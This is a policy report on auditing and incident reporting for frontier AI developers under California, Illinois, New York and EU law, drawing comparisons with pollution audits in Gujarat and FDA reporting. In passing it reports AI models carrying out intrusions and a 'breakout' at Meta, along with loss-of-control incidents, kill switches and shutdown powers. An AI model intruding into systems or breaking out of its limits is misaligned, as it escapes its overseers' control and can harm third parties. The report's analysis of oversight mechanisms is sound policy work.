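A penalty for a false or missing report matters only if someone finds the violation, and most of the evidence is in records that outsiders can't read. An independent auditor is a person or firm outside the company that gets access to its internal records, systems or staff to check what it has reported. The auditor can verify claims that other readers have to take on trust, such as that a committee reviewed a model before its release. How much an audit reveals depends on the auditor's job and who hired them.

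### What an auditor could check

One job for an independent auditor is to check whether a developer followed its own framework. The auditor needs the unredacted framework, the minutes and approvals for each release, dated test results and interviews with the staff involved, but doesn't need access to the model. In the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute, an auditor could have established which safeguards OpenAI had in place at release and what its staff knew about the model's autonomy. The auditor might also have learned from old drafts what the disputed sentence was supposed to mean, though a court would have to decide whether that mattered. But a developer with a vague framework will pass this kind of audit easily.

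Repeating a developer's measurements is a job for technical specialists. They need the exact version of the model that the developer tested, with its safeguards removed, as well as the test questions, the settings and enough computing power to rerun the tests. Outside replications of public tests often differ from the developer's results because the outside testers lack some of these. An auditor who has them all can tell whether a result differs because of an honest difference in method or because the developer's number is wrong. But the auditor may learn little about whether the developer chose the right tests.

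The third job, searching for incidents that the developer never reported, requires the most access. The auditor has to read test logs, security alerts and internal messages of its own choosing. After the Hugging Face intrusion, METR and Redwood Research had a limited version of this access, covering 18 days of activity. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, says such voluntary investigations produced concrete lessons but left important questions open because their scope was limited.

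Random sampling works well for checking the statements in a report but is almost useless for finding rare incidents in logs. Anthropic found three intrusions in about 141,000 logs. If each intrusion appeared in one log, an auditor who read 1,000 logs at random would have had a 2% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, the auditor would have had to read about 89,000. An auditor therefore has to search the whole set with software or start from a lead, such as a victim's complaint or an employee's tip.

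### The audits that current laws require

| Law | Regular audit | What the auditor checks | Who gets the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete Act (California) | Every three years from 1 January 2028 | Handling of deletion requests from DROP | CalPrivacy, if it asks in writing |
| SB 53 (California) | None | | |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Yearly from 1 January 2028 | Compliance with the section on frameworks | The developer, with rules on publication |
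| RAISE Act (New York) | None | | |
| AI Act (European Union) | None for general-purpose models | | |
| Local Law 144 (New York City) | Yearly since July 2023 | Differences in selection rates by race and gender | The public, if the employer posts the results |

The Delete Act's audits may not fix the problem behind the 9% figure. In Counsel Stack's copy of the statute, the auditor checks whether a data broker complies with "this section", which covers DROP deletions. The duty to publish request counts is in a different section, so a broker could pass its audit without publishing them, unless CalPrivacy's rules widen the audit. CalPrivacy's instruction page for brokers does describe the audit more broadly, as covering the requirements under the law.

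A broker must keep the audit report for at least six years, according to *SB 361*, a summary by the law firm Wiley. From 2029, it must also state at registration whether it has been audited and, if so, the latest year in which it submitted a report (Counsel Stack has the wording). The public will be able to see which brokers report having had no audit, but not what auditors found at the others.

CalPrivacy is still working out who may do these audits. Bloomberg Government's *California Privacy Agency Seeks Feedback on Data Broker Audits* (2026) reports that in April the agency asked for comments on what credentials would ensure auditors were independent and what records brokers should have to keep. Draft rules that CalPrivacy (2026) issued in July define an auditor as a third party that meets a set of requirements. They also define a term for the set of deletion lists that a broker downloads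 in one session, which could help an auditor trace a download from the state's list to the broker's own records.

According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), the committee's July 2025 amendments to California's SB 53 would have required yearly third-party audits of whether AI developers complied with their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the "nascent industry of AI auditors" time to grow. The enacted law does not include it.

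Another provision in that version would have helped readers judge outside evaluations by requiring developers to disclose how much access they gave evaluators before release, whether the evaluators were independent, and any limits they put on what evaluators could tell the public or the government. The enacted law requires developers to disclose only the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved. A report can therefore state that outsiders tested a model for two weeks without mentioning that the developer could veto what they published.

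In Illinois, the audit requirement applies to a large developer from January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as one, whichever is later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor's report must describe how the developer has or hasn't complied with the law's section on frameworks, and must make recommendations, according to DLA Piper (2026).

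The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the job, including unredacted versions of what it has published. Wilson Sonsini adds that the developer may impose security and confidentiality protocols. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* quotes the law as requiring the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Crowell & Moring describes the audits as examining a model's risks and mitigations, but the duty DLA Piper quotes is to audit compliance, which is the first of the jobs above. An Illinois auditor would probably have to check that a developer has a process for handling incidents, since the framework covers that, but wouldn't have to search the logs for incidents the process missed.

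**New York and the EU.** While New York's bill was pending, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) noted that the state was considering yearly audits, but the final law doesn't include them. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself, or appoint independent experts to do it, when it needs to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk. The Commission then picks the examiner and reads the result, but it doesn't have to examine any particular developer. According to GovAI, the EU's reporting rules don't require an independent investigation after an incident either. OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the Hugging Face intrusion.

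### California's new rules for auditors

On 9 September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws about the auditors themselves. Neither obliges a developer to hire one.

SB 813 creates a state designation for "independent verification organizations", auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. By January 2028 the Government Operations Agency, which oversees the state's administrative departments, must set the criteria for earning the designation and the procedures for revoking it. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organizations charge the companies they assess market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. They must send the agency and the legislature a yearly report on their methods, governance and funding, but it need not include what they found at any company.

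The office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the scheme voluntary. An earlier version gave the state a stronger role. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have set up a commission to write two sets of standards for auditors, one for minimum legal compliance and another for companies that substantially exceeded it. Under the enacted law, the agency identifies criteria for auditors, who largely choose their own methods. Companies have one modest incentive to take part, because the fact that an audit took place is relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system.

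AB 1405 covers anyone who audits an AI system for compliance with state law. From January 2029 such auditors must register, and the state will publish their details and standard procedures. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) reproduces the rules on independence:

- Auditors may not have a financial or other interest that would impair their objectivity, apart from reasonable pay for the audit.
- They may not audit a system or process that they helped to design or run.
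- People may not work on an audit if they had significant responsibility for its subject at the same company in the previous 12 months.
- They may not seek or accept a job with the company during the audit.

An earlier draft of the law barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit, but the final version lets them accept one the next day. Accountants licensed in California can follow their own profession's standards instead.

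The auditor's report has to list anything in the audit's scope that the auditor didn't assess, and any serious gaps in access or evidence. That would be very useful to readers, because a clean result means little if the auditor never saw the logs. But the report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

Governor Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26*, signed on 18 September, moved much of this work earlier. The agency must finish its criteria for verification organizations by 1 May 2027 and set up the registry by 1 December 2027. The order doesn't change the statutory date from which unregistered auditors must stop working.

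### Proposals for mandatory oversight

The same order directed the agency to advise on going much further by placing verification organizations inside every large developer's labs, having them verify the frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments that SB 53 requires, and testing a "kill switch" for frontier models. The agency also had to advise on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, such as the recent ones.

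The resulting recommendations came out on 18 November 2026, but the legislature would have to pass them. According to the Governor of California's summary, the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies, and companies would undergo independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. The summary also lists expanded incident reporting, verified plans for shutting models down and a state power to order a shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor.

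Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Washenko reported in December that the proposed Assure Act would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies and extend the state's rules to model development.

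If the law required both on-site auditors and wider incident reporting, auditors could check whether a developer had reported a much larger set of incidents than SB 53 now covers. Under the current definition, an auditor could find something like the Hugging Face intrusion in the logs and correctly conclude that the developer had complied without reporting it.

### Auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether audits work comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required certain polluting factories to hire outside auditors. The auditors measured each factory's emissions and reported them to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

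*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomized trial of 473 plants. About half of them carried on as before. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other technicians then repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

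Under the old arrangement, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), but independent measurements showed that 59% did. A regulator who trusted the audits would have known about roughly one violator in eight. The auditors' readings tended to cluster just below the limit, which suggests that many readings were invented.

Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant was within the limit. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest ones. Auditors who worked under both arrangements during the trial reported more truthfully when the plant wasn't paying them, so the false reporting was mainly due to incentives rather than a few dishonest firms.

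The trial can't show which of the changes mattered most, because the researchers introduced them as a package. Its lessons also apply better to some AI audits than to others. Emissions are a physical quantity with a legal limit, and a second visit can show that the first reading was wrong. Rerunning a developer's tests to check its reported scores is fairly similar. The lessons apply less well to judging whether a developer "approaches" a topic as its framework describes, because two honest auditors could disagree.

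### The bias audits in New York City

Local Law 144 uses the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The employer, or the company that sells the hiring software, chooses and pays the auditor. The law bars auditors who helped build or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the seller, but the auditors it allows still depend on those companies for future contracts.

Only 2% of the published ratios that Wright and colleagues collected fell below the customary warning level. But employers could keep a bad audit to themselves, so that figure can't show how often auditors found a problem.

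This differs from the problem in Gujarat, where the auditors' reports were false. In New York City the auditors may have reported accurately to their clients, who could still have kept bad results to themselves. Sending every report to the regulator would help with that, but central payment wouldn't fix it.

The rules on what an auditor may measure can also make an accurate, public audit uninformative. The city allows an audit to pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose that at one employer the tool selects 30 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.6. At the other employers together it selects 500 of 1,000 women and 500 of 1,000 men. The pooled ratio is 0.96, and the first employer can post it. An AI developer that skipped a required test for one model could get a similar result by asking an auditor to examine all its models together.

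The city's own checks did little to make up for this, because its consumer protection department missed most of the potential problems that the State Comptroller's staff found in the same audits. A regulator that rechecks audits needs enough skill and time to find what the first auditor missed.

### Who hires the auditor and who checks the audit

None of the state laws adopts the arrangement that worked in Gujarat. Developers in Illinois hire their own auditors, as California's data brokers will, and SB 813 expressly allows the assessed company to pay. The conflict-of-interest rules cover auditors who own shares in the client or used to work there, but not the ordinary risk that a strict auditor may lose the client to a lenient one.

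California also has little chance of discovering a lenient audit. Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate an auditor when someone reports misconduct, and can then remove the auditor from the registry. But the people best placed to complain are those who have read the audit, and the audited company has no reason to object to a result that is too favourable. That leaves the auditor's own employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

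A state could fix much of this without writing new technical standards. It could collect a fee from each large developer, assign it a designated verification organization at random, and have a second team recheck some of the audits. If the state rechecked one audit in five and always caught a false one, an auditor who falsified one report a year would have a 67% chance of being caught within five years. Losing the designation would probably cost the auditor more than one client's fee. Random assignment would work even with a handful of auditors, because it only has to stop developers from picking their own.

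Publishing the audit reports would add some pressure. Illinois has rules on publication, so outsiders may be able to compare what different auditors report about similar frameworks. A report that finds full compliance and lists no limits on the auditor's access would deserve more suspicion than one that lists several limits.

### Objections to mandatory audits

Auditors are in short supply, which supports critics of early audit requirements. The Assembly committee that proposed yearly audits for SB 53 would have given the auditing industry until 2030 to grow, and Illinois has given it until 2028. Bommasani and colleagues also describe the science of evaluating AI as immature, so an auditor who repeats a measurement may have no agreed standard to apply. The field is small. Since contributing to the guide by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, one person has moved to Anthropic, another to OpenAI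 and a third to Cal OES. These moves are not improper, but a strict rule against recent ties to a developer would disqualify many of the people who understand frontier models best.

The shortage of specialists matters less for some audit tasks than for others. Accounting firms already have plenty of people who can check meeting minutes to see whether a committee approved a release before it happened. There are also few large developers to audit. A state could start with compliance checks like this and add repeated measurements as more specialists became available. A requirement with a fixed date would give firms a reason to train them.

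Developers also worry about trade secrets. An auditor who works for several competitors will see how each trains and tests its models. Illinois handles this by letting developers impose confidentiality protocols, much as companies do with the accountants who see their finances. This is a good answer as long as the protocols limit what the auditor can disclose without limiting what the auditor can read. METR and Redwood Research agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, and a mandatory auditor shouldn't be able to accept that kind of restriction.

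Security is a more serious objection, because the material includes model weights and tests of whether a model can help make weapons, and each extra person with access increases the risk of a leak. But compliance checks don't require the weights, and auditors can repeat measurements on the developer's own computers without taking any material away. The proposal to put auditors inside the labs would also reduce the risk of leaks. However, the auditors would work beside the same engineers for months, which may make them less willing to report a failure, so the state would need to rotate them.

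The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both September laws because they would create separate California standards while national and international ones were still developing, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI supported them. A developer that must be audited under Illinois law in 2028 could face a second set of audits if California makes them compulsory too. SB 813 addresses this by requiring the agency to accept, where practicable, reports that companies have prepared for similar requirements elsewhere.

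The direct cost of an audit is a weak objection for large AI developers. Illinois applies its duty to those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, as Latham & Watkins note, so even a $1 million audit would take at most 0.2% of revenue. Cost is a stronger objection for data brokers, many of which are small. Suppose a broker's audit costs $30,000 every three years, or $10,000 a year. With the $9,500 registration fee, staying registered would then cost $19,500 a year. If an unregistered broker that was caught owed only the fee and the $73,000 fine, not registering would be cheaper on average unless the chance of being caught was above about 24%, roughly double the figure without audits. Audits could therefore discourage some brokers from registering, even while making the registered ones more reliable.

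## Estimating how complete AI safety reports could be

The 9% figure is a poor starting point for estimating how complete AI developers' reports could be, because it is an all-or-nothing score on one small duty. Half of the brokers that failed had posted no counts, whereas the big American AI developers have all published at least a framework.

The brokers that posted something are a closer match for frontier AI developers, because a developer with a published framework may also decide to report and then leave things out. Each of those 284 companies should have posted five counts, for a total of 1,420. They posted 1,204, or 85%.

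Even the 85% figure covers only one aspect of an AI developer's reporting. A developer could file every document and address every topic, yet leave an intrusion unreported or make statements nobody can test. It makes sense to estimate four things separately: how many covered developers file the required documents, how many of the required items the documents contain, how many statements in them an outsider can test, and how many serious incidents developers report to the state.

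### How AI developers differ from brokers

| Feature | Data brokers | Large AI developers | Likely effect on AI reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | 522 registrations | Probably fewer than a dozen | More complete |
| Size | Many small firms | Revenue above $500 million | Slightly more complete |
| Public attention | Little | Heavy, but only for public documents | More complete documents |
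| Standard form | In the registry, not on websites | None for frameworks, a very short one for incidents | No advantage |
| Penalty for omissions | None for most missing web counts | Up to $1 million per violation | Slightly more complete |
| Second source | The registry, and people who sent requests | The released model, but rarely anything for incidents | Fewer incidents reported |
| Damage from an honest report | Slight | Slight for a framework, possibly severe for an incident | Fewer incidents reported |

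The small number of companies probably helps completeness most. In one afternoon, an official could write to every developer that SB 53 plainly covers. CalPrivacy can't give that much attention to each of more than 500 brokers.

Large developers have less of an advantage in reporting completely than their size suggests. Moody's was among the silent brokers, and many of the popular websites that Gueorguieva and colleagues sampled also had gaps in their figures.

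The best reason for pessimism is that an honest report can hurt the developer that publishes it. A broker reveals very little by publishing its request counts. Among brokers that reported, a quarter had received about 221 requests or fewer in 2024 and a quarter about 63,000 or more, so hardly any number would embarrass a broker. Yet almost half of all brokers posted nothing. If companies leave out figures this harmless, AI developers have at least as much reason to leave out incidents that could get them sued.

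Frameworks are different, because a developer describes its precautions in its own words and may win customers by doing so. A single overall rate for AI developers would therefore combine documents they are fairly happy to publish with events they would prefer to keep private.

### What other self-reporting laws have achieved

Reporting on clinical trials and medical devices is more like reporting on AI incidents, because an honest report about a drug or a pacemaker can also hurt the company that files it. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007 requires sponsors of certain trials to register them and submit results to a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov (King & Spalding, *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov*, 2026). Results are due a year after the trial is complete. According to a news release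 from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA, 2026), 29.6% of the trials that were past their deadline and very likely covered by the law had no results.

The European Union imposes a similar duty for drug trials. Clinical Leader's *Under Half Of CTIS Trials Met Results Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the first assessment of compliance in the EU's current trial database.

US device makers must tell the FDA within 30 days of learning that a device has malfunctioned or may have contributed to a death or serious injury. A March 2025 press release from BMJ Group, *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns*, summarises a study of 4.4 million of these reports. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) covers a newer study of summary reports, in which a manufacturer describes many events at once.

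| Duty | Sample | Measured completeness | What changed it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post US trial results within a year | Trials past their deadline and very likely covered | 70.4% had posted results | Probably the mandate itself, and official warning letters | FDA |
| Post EU drug trial results | Phase II–IV trials that owed results | Fewer than half complied fully and on time | No measured effect | Clinical Leader |
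| Report US device events within 30 days | 4,432,548 reports, September 2019 to December 2022 | 71.0% on time, 13.5% late, 15.5% without usable dates | No measured effect | BMJ Group |
| Describe US device events in summary reports | Summary reports filed under exemptions | 57% identified no device or use problem | Exemptions let the practice continue after 2019 | Kenner |

Manufacturers demonstrably filed about 600,000 reports late. BMJ Group's opening claim that they filed more than 1.2 million late also counts 685,094 reports with missing or invalid dates, some of which may have been on time. Because manufacturers didn't date those reports properly, the share filed late can only be narrowed to between 13.5% and 29%.

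The study also excludes events that manufacturers never reported, because it begins with the reports the FDA received. Its 71% is the share of those reports that arrived on time. Anyone who used it to predict how many AI incidents developers will report would be too optimistic.

#### Bad news and missing reports

Device makers were late with 22.4% of dated reports on high-risk devices and 6.9% of those on low-risk ones, which fits the idea that companies delay reporting bad news. But they were late less often when the harm was more serious. They were demonstrably late with 14.0% of malfunction reports, 12.8% of injury reports and 7.4% of death reports. Perhaps they report deaths faster because a hospital and a family already know about them, while the manufacturer may be the only one who knows about a malfunction that hurt nobody.

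If AI developers behave the same way, they will promptly report disasters that the state would have learned about anyway, but will be late to report near misses that only they saw, or won't report them at all.

The FDA also says that companies often fail to disclose negative trial results, so the public record overstates how often treatments succeed. Suppose that 100 trials split evenly between good and bad results, and that sponsors post 45 of the good ones and 25 of the bad ones. The record is 70% complete, but 64% of the posted trials had good results. The FDA's 29.6% doesn't show how skewed the real record is, because the agency doesn't break down the missing results by outcome.

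This matters for SB 53 because, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks that can guide later policy. A record missing 30% of incidents at random would still be quite useful for that, but it could mislead lawmakers badly if the missing incidents were the ones that most embarrassed their developers.

#### Mandates and letters

The duty to report seems to help even when nobody enforces it. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* looked at 1,091 trials at seven universities that finished between 2014 and 2017. Summary results were on the registry for 46% of them, compared with 77% in an earlier study of trials under a federal mandate. The two groups differ in other ways, so the mandate may not explain the whole gap.

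It doesn't get everyone to comply, though. *Strengthening the FDA's Enforcement of ClinicalTrials.gov Reporting Requirements* (Ramachandran, Morten and Ross, 2021) cites estimates that sponsors missed the deadline for about 60% of trials and that more than 30% still had no reported results. Of the 40 US research universities with the most covered trials, only 17 had complied fully. These are large institutions with plenty of lawyers, which is another reason not to count too much on AI developers' size to make them comply. The share of trials without results was about the same in 2026 as in 2021, although the two estimates may not cover comparable trials.

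Warning letters from the regulator did get sponsors to report. Ramachandran and colleagues used a public records request to obtain the 57 warnings about missing results that the FDA had sent between 2013 and April 2021. More than 90% of the recipients went on to report, taking a median of about three weeks. The FDA chose whom to warn and there was no comparison group, so some of these sponsors might have reported anyway. But it's unlikely that so many would have reported within weeks of a warning by coincidence.

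The law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day, so the warnings carried a real threat. UAEM's *Analyzing Delays and Enforcement Challenges in FDA Clinical Trial Reporting Oversight* found that the FDA's formal notices of noncompliance, the next step after a warning, led to even faster reporting of trial results.

Letters from campaigners seem to have much less effect. UAEM, a group that campaigns for access to medicines, pressed 39 sponsors with poor records to report. UAEM's *FDAAA 801 Compliance Outreach and Impact Analysis* (2026) gives the average improvement as 2.17% between December 2025 and March 2026, and some sponsors got worse. The two efforts aren't strictly comparable, since the FDA wrote about particular trials and UAEM measured each sponsor's whole record. On 30 March 2026 the FDA tried its own approach much more broadly, sending reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers.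 The results should show whether a letter still works when thousands of others get the same one.

California wouldn't face that problem with AI developers. If a transparency report is missing an item, the Attorney General could send the developer a letter naming it. That would cost almost nothing and would probably work better than another article by a watchdog group.

#### Forms with nothing in them

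Device makers already use a standard form, but Kenner's account shows that their reports can still be incomplete or wrong. In the summary reports, 38% of entries for the device problem were "insufficient information". Device makers also marked 11% of reports as covering one event when they covered several, which hid nearly 12,000 events. In Europe, some trial sponsors uploaded scientific summaries that left out participant numbers or data on the trial's main outcome.

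The history of summary reporting is a warning for SB 53 in particular. For years the FDA let some device makers send quarterly spreadsheets instead of individual reports. According to KFF Health News' *Hidden Harm*, the programme received reports of more than 480,000 injuries or malfunctions in 2017 alone, and more than a million reports accumulated over about 15 years in a database that only the FDA could open. The FDA ended the programme in 2019, citing transparency, but kept allowing summary reports through exemptions it never made public.

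SB 53's confidential internal-use summaries have the same basic design. The agency may get good information this way, as the FDA maintained it did. But AI researchers won't be able to see a pattern in the summaries, just as doctors and patients couldn't see the pattern of injuries in the device reports.

### Four estimates

The figures below are judgements about large frontier developers under SB 53. Nobody has measured any of the four quantities directly. Each of the last three columns shows how the estimates would change if California made only one reform.

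| Quantity | Current law | Standard form | Wider incident definition | Mandatory audits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered developers that have filed the required public documents | 80–100% | No change | No change | Slightly higher |
| Framework topics with a specific answer | 50–85% | 70–90% | No change | Slightly higher |
| Statements an outsider can test | 30–60% | 40–65% | No change | No change unless the audits are public |
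| Serious incidents that developers report because the law requires it | Under 10% | No change | 20–60% | Under 10%, or 40–80% with a wider definition and log searches |

**Filing.** All five American companies in the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index had published a framework, and the low end of the range allows for one company in five failing to file. Late documents will probably be more common than missing ones, since about half of the trials that missed the FDA's deadline reported results later. The estimate leaves out foreign developers because it is unclear which of them the law covers, and the range is much too high if the law covers all four in the index. An official list of covered companies would settle which ones are covered faster than further study of their documents.

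**Required items.** Five of the framework's ten topics are easy to mark as present or absent, and the other five, such as capability thresholds, are easy to answer vaguely. Suppose developers address 95% of the topics. That is higher than the brokers' 85%, but plausible for a lawyer working down a list of headings. If half of the answers on the five vaguer topics are specific enough to test, 71% of the topics have a useful answer. The figure falls to 48% if none are specific and rises to 86% if four in five are.

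If any sentence on the right subject counts as an answer, the estimated rate is about 95%. Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from how strictly answers are judged.

**Testable statements.** Developers make eight main kinds of statement. The public can test about three of them (38%), such as scores on public tests, or five (63%) if outside evaluators are allowed to talk. The estimated range starts a little below 38% because frameworks consist mostly of internal procedures.

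This is the least reliable of the four estimates, because it counts kinds of statement, and a real report may contain many more statements of one kind than another. Listing every statement in a few system cards would give a proper count. The share is probably lower, perhaps 10% to 30%, among statements that a decision to release a model depended on, since many of those concern confidential tests. Testable statements can also be wrong. Among brokers whose figures were available in two places, 45% had at least one figure that conflicted.

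**Incidents.** At least six incidents that most people would call serious became public in 2026: the Hugging Face intrusion, the hijacked German website, three intrusions by Anthropic's models and the breakout at Meta. According to Cal OES or Mission Local, SB 53 didn't require a report on any of them. The estimate of under 10% allows for reportable incidents the public hasn't heard about. It excludes what developers told the state voluntarily, which may be a lot.

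It makes no sense to give a percentage for how many of the incidents that SB 53 does cover get reported, because there may have been one such incident in 2026 or none. The rate is probably lower than the rate for documents, since often only the developer knows that a report is due and filing it could be expensive. If Cal OES decided that the deception category covers intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, both incident figures would need a new estimate.

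### How reforms would change the estimates

A standard form would help most with the required items. It could have boxes for the number that defines each threshold, the name of the committee that can stop a release, and the version of the model behind each test result. But the device reports suggest that some of the filled-in boxes would lack specific answers. If developers filled in 95% of the boxes but gave the equivalent of "insufficient information" in 38% of the ones they filled in on the five vaguer topics, 77% of topics would have a specific answer, only slightly better than the 71% in the example above. To raise that share much further, the form would have to reject such answers or require the developer to give a date by which it will have the information.

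Naming the model version would also make more test results repeatable, so the third estimate rises a little. A form wouldn't increase the share of incidents reported, but it could include a yearly declaration that the developer had none. A developer that reported no incidents would then have made a statement that someone could later prove false.

A wider incident definition would help most with malfunctions that cause no injury, where SB 53 is weakest. Its definition usually excludes them, however alarming they are. Bommasani and colleagues recommended adverse event reporting in 2025 as a way to monitor what models do after release. The device law requires a broad version of such reporting, and about 65% of the device reports in the BMJ study concerned malfunctions rather than injuries or deaths.

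The range of 20% to 60% is based on treating the trial results as a rough upper limit. Sponsors reported about 40% of trials on time and about 70% eventually, but they had registered many of those trials in advance and always knew when one had ended. An AI developer must first notice an incident, and no one outside the company knows to expect a report.

A wider definition could also make compliance look worse while the state learns more. Suppose there are 40 serious incidents in a year. Under a narrow definition that covers two of them, developers report both. Their compliance rate is 100%, but the state learns of only 5% of the incidents. Under a wide definition that covers 30, developers report 15. Their compliance rate falls to 50%, but the state learns of about 38% of the incidents.

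The risk is that a regulator that receives huge numbers of reports will come to accept spreadsheets instead, as the FDA did under its summary programme. The governor's office gave a far smaller figure in November, "dozens" of incidents, but companies now run very large numbers of AI agents, and one fault could produce thousands of events. A rule letting developers group events with the same cause, while stating how many there were, would be better than an exemption the agency grants in private.

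Mandatory audits would make the least difference to what the public can test, unless the state published the results. For incidents, the gain would depend on how the law defines an incident and whether auditors search the logs. An editorial published with the BMJ device study similarly argues that medical regulators can't rely on companies to send in reports and should look for harm in routine health records. The closest equivalent in AI is a search like the one Anthropic ran on its own test logs.

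The 40% to 80% range assumes that auditors do this every year under a wider definition. If each developer picks and pays its own auditor, the experience of Gujarat's factories suggests that completeness would be near the bottom of that range.
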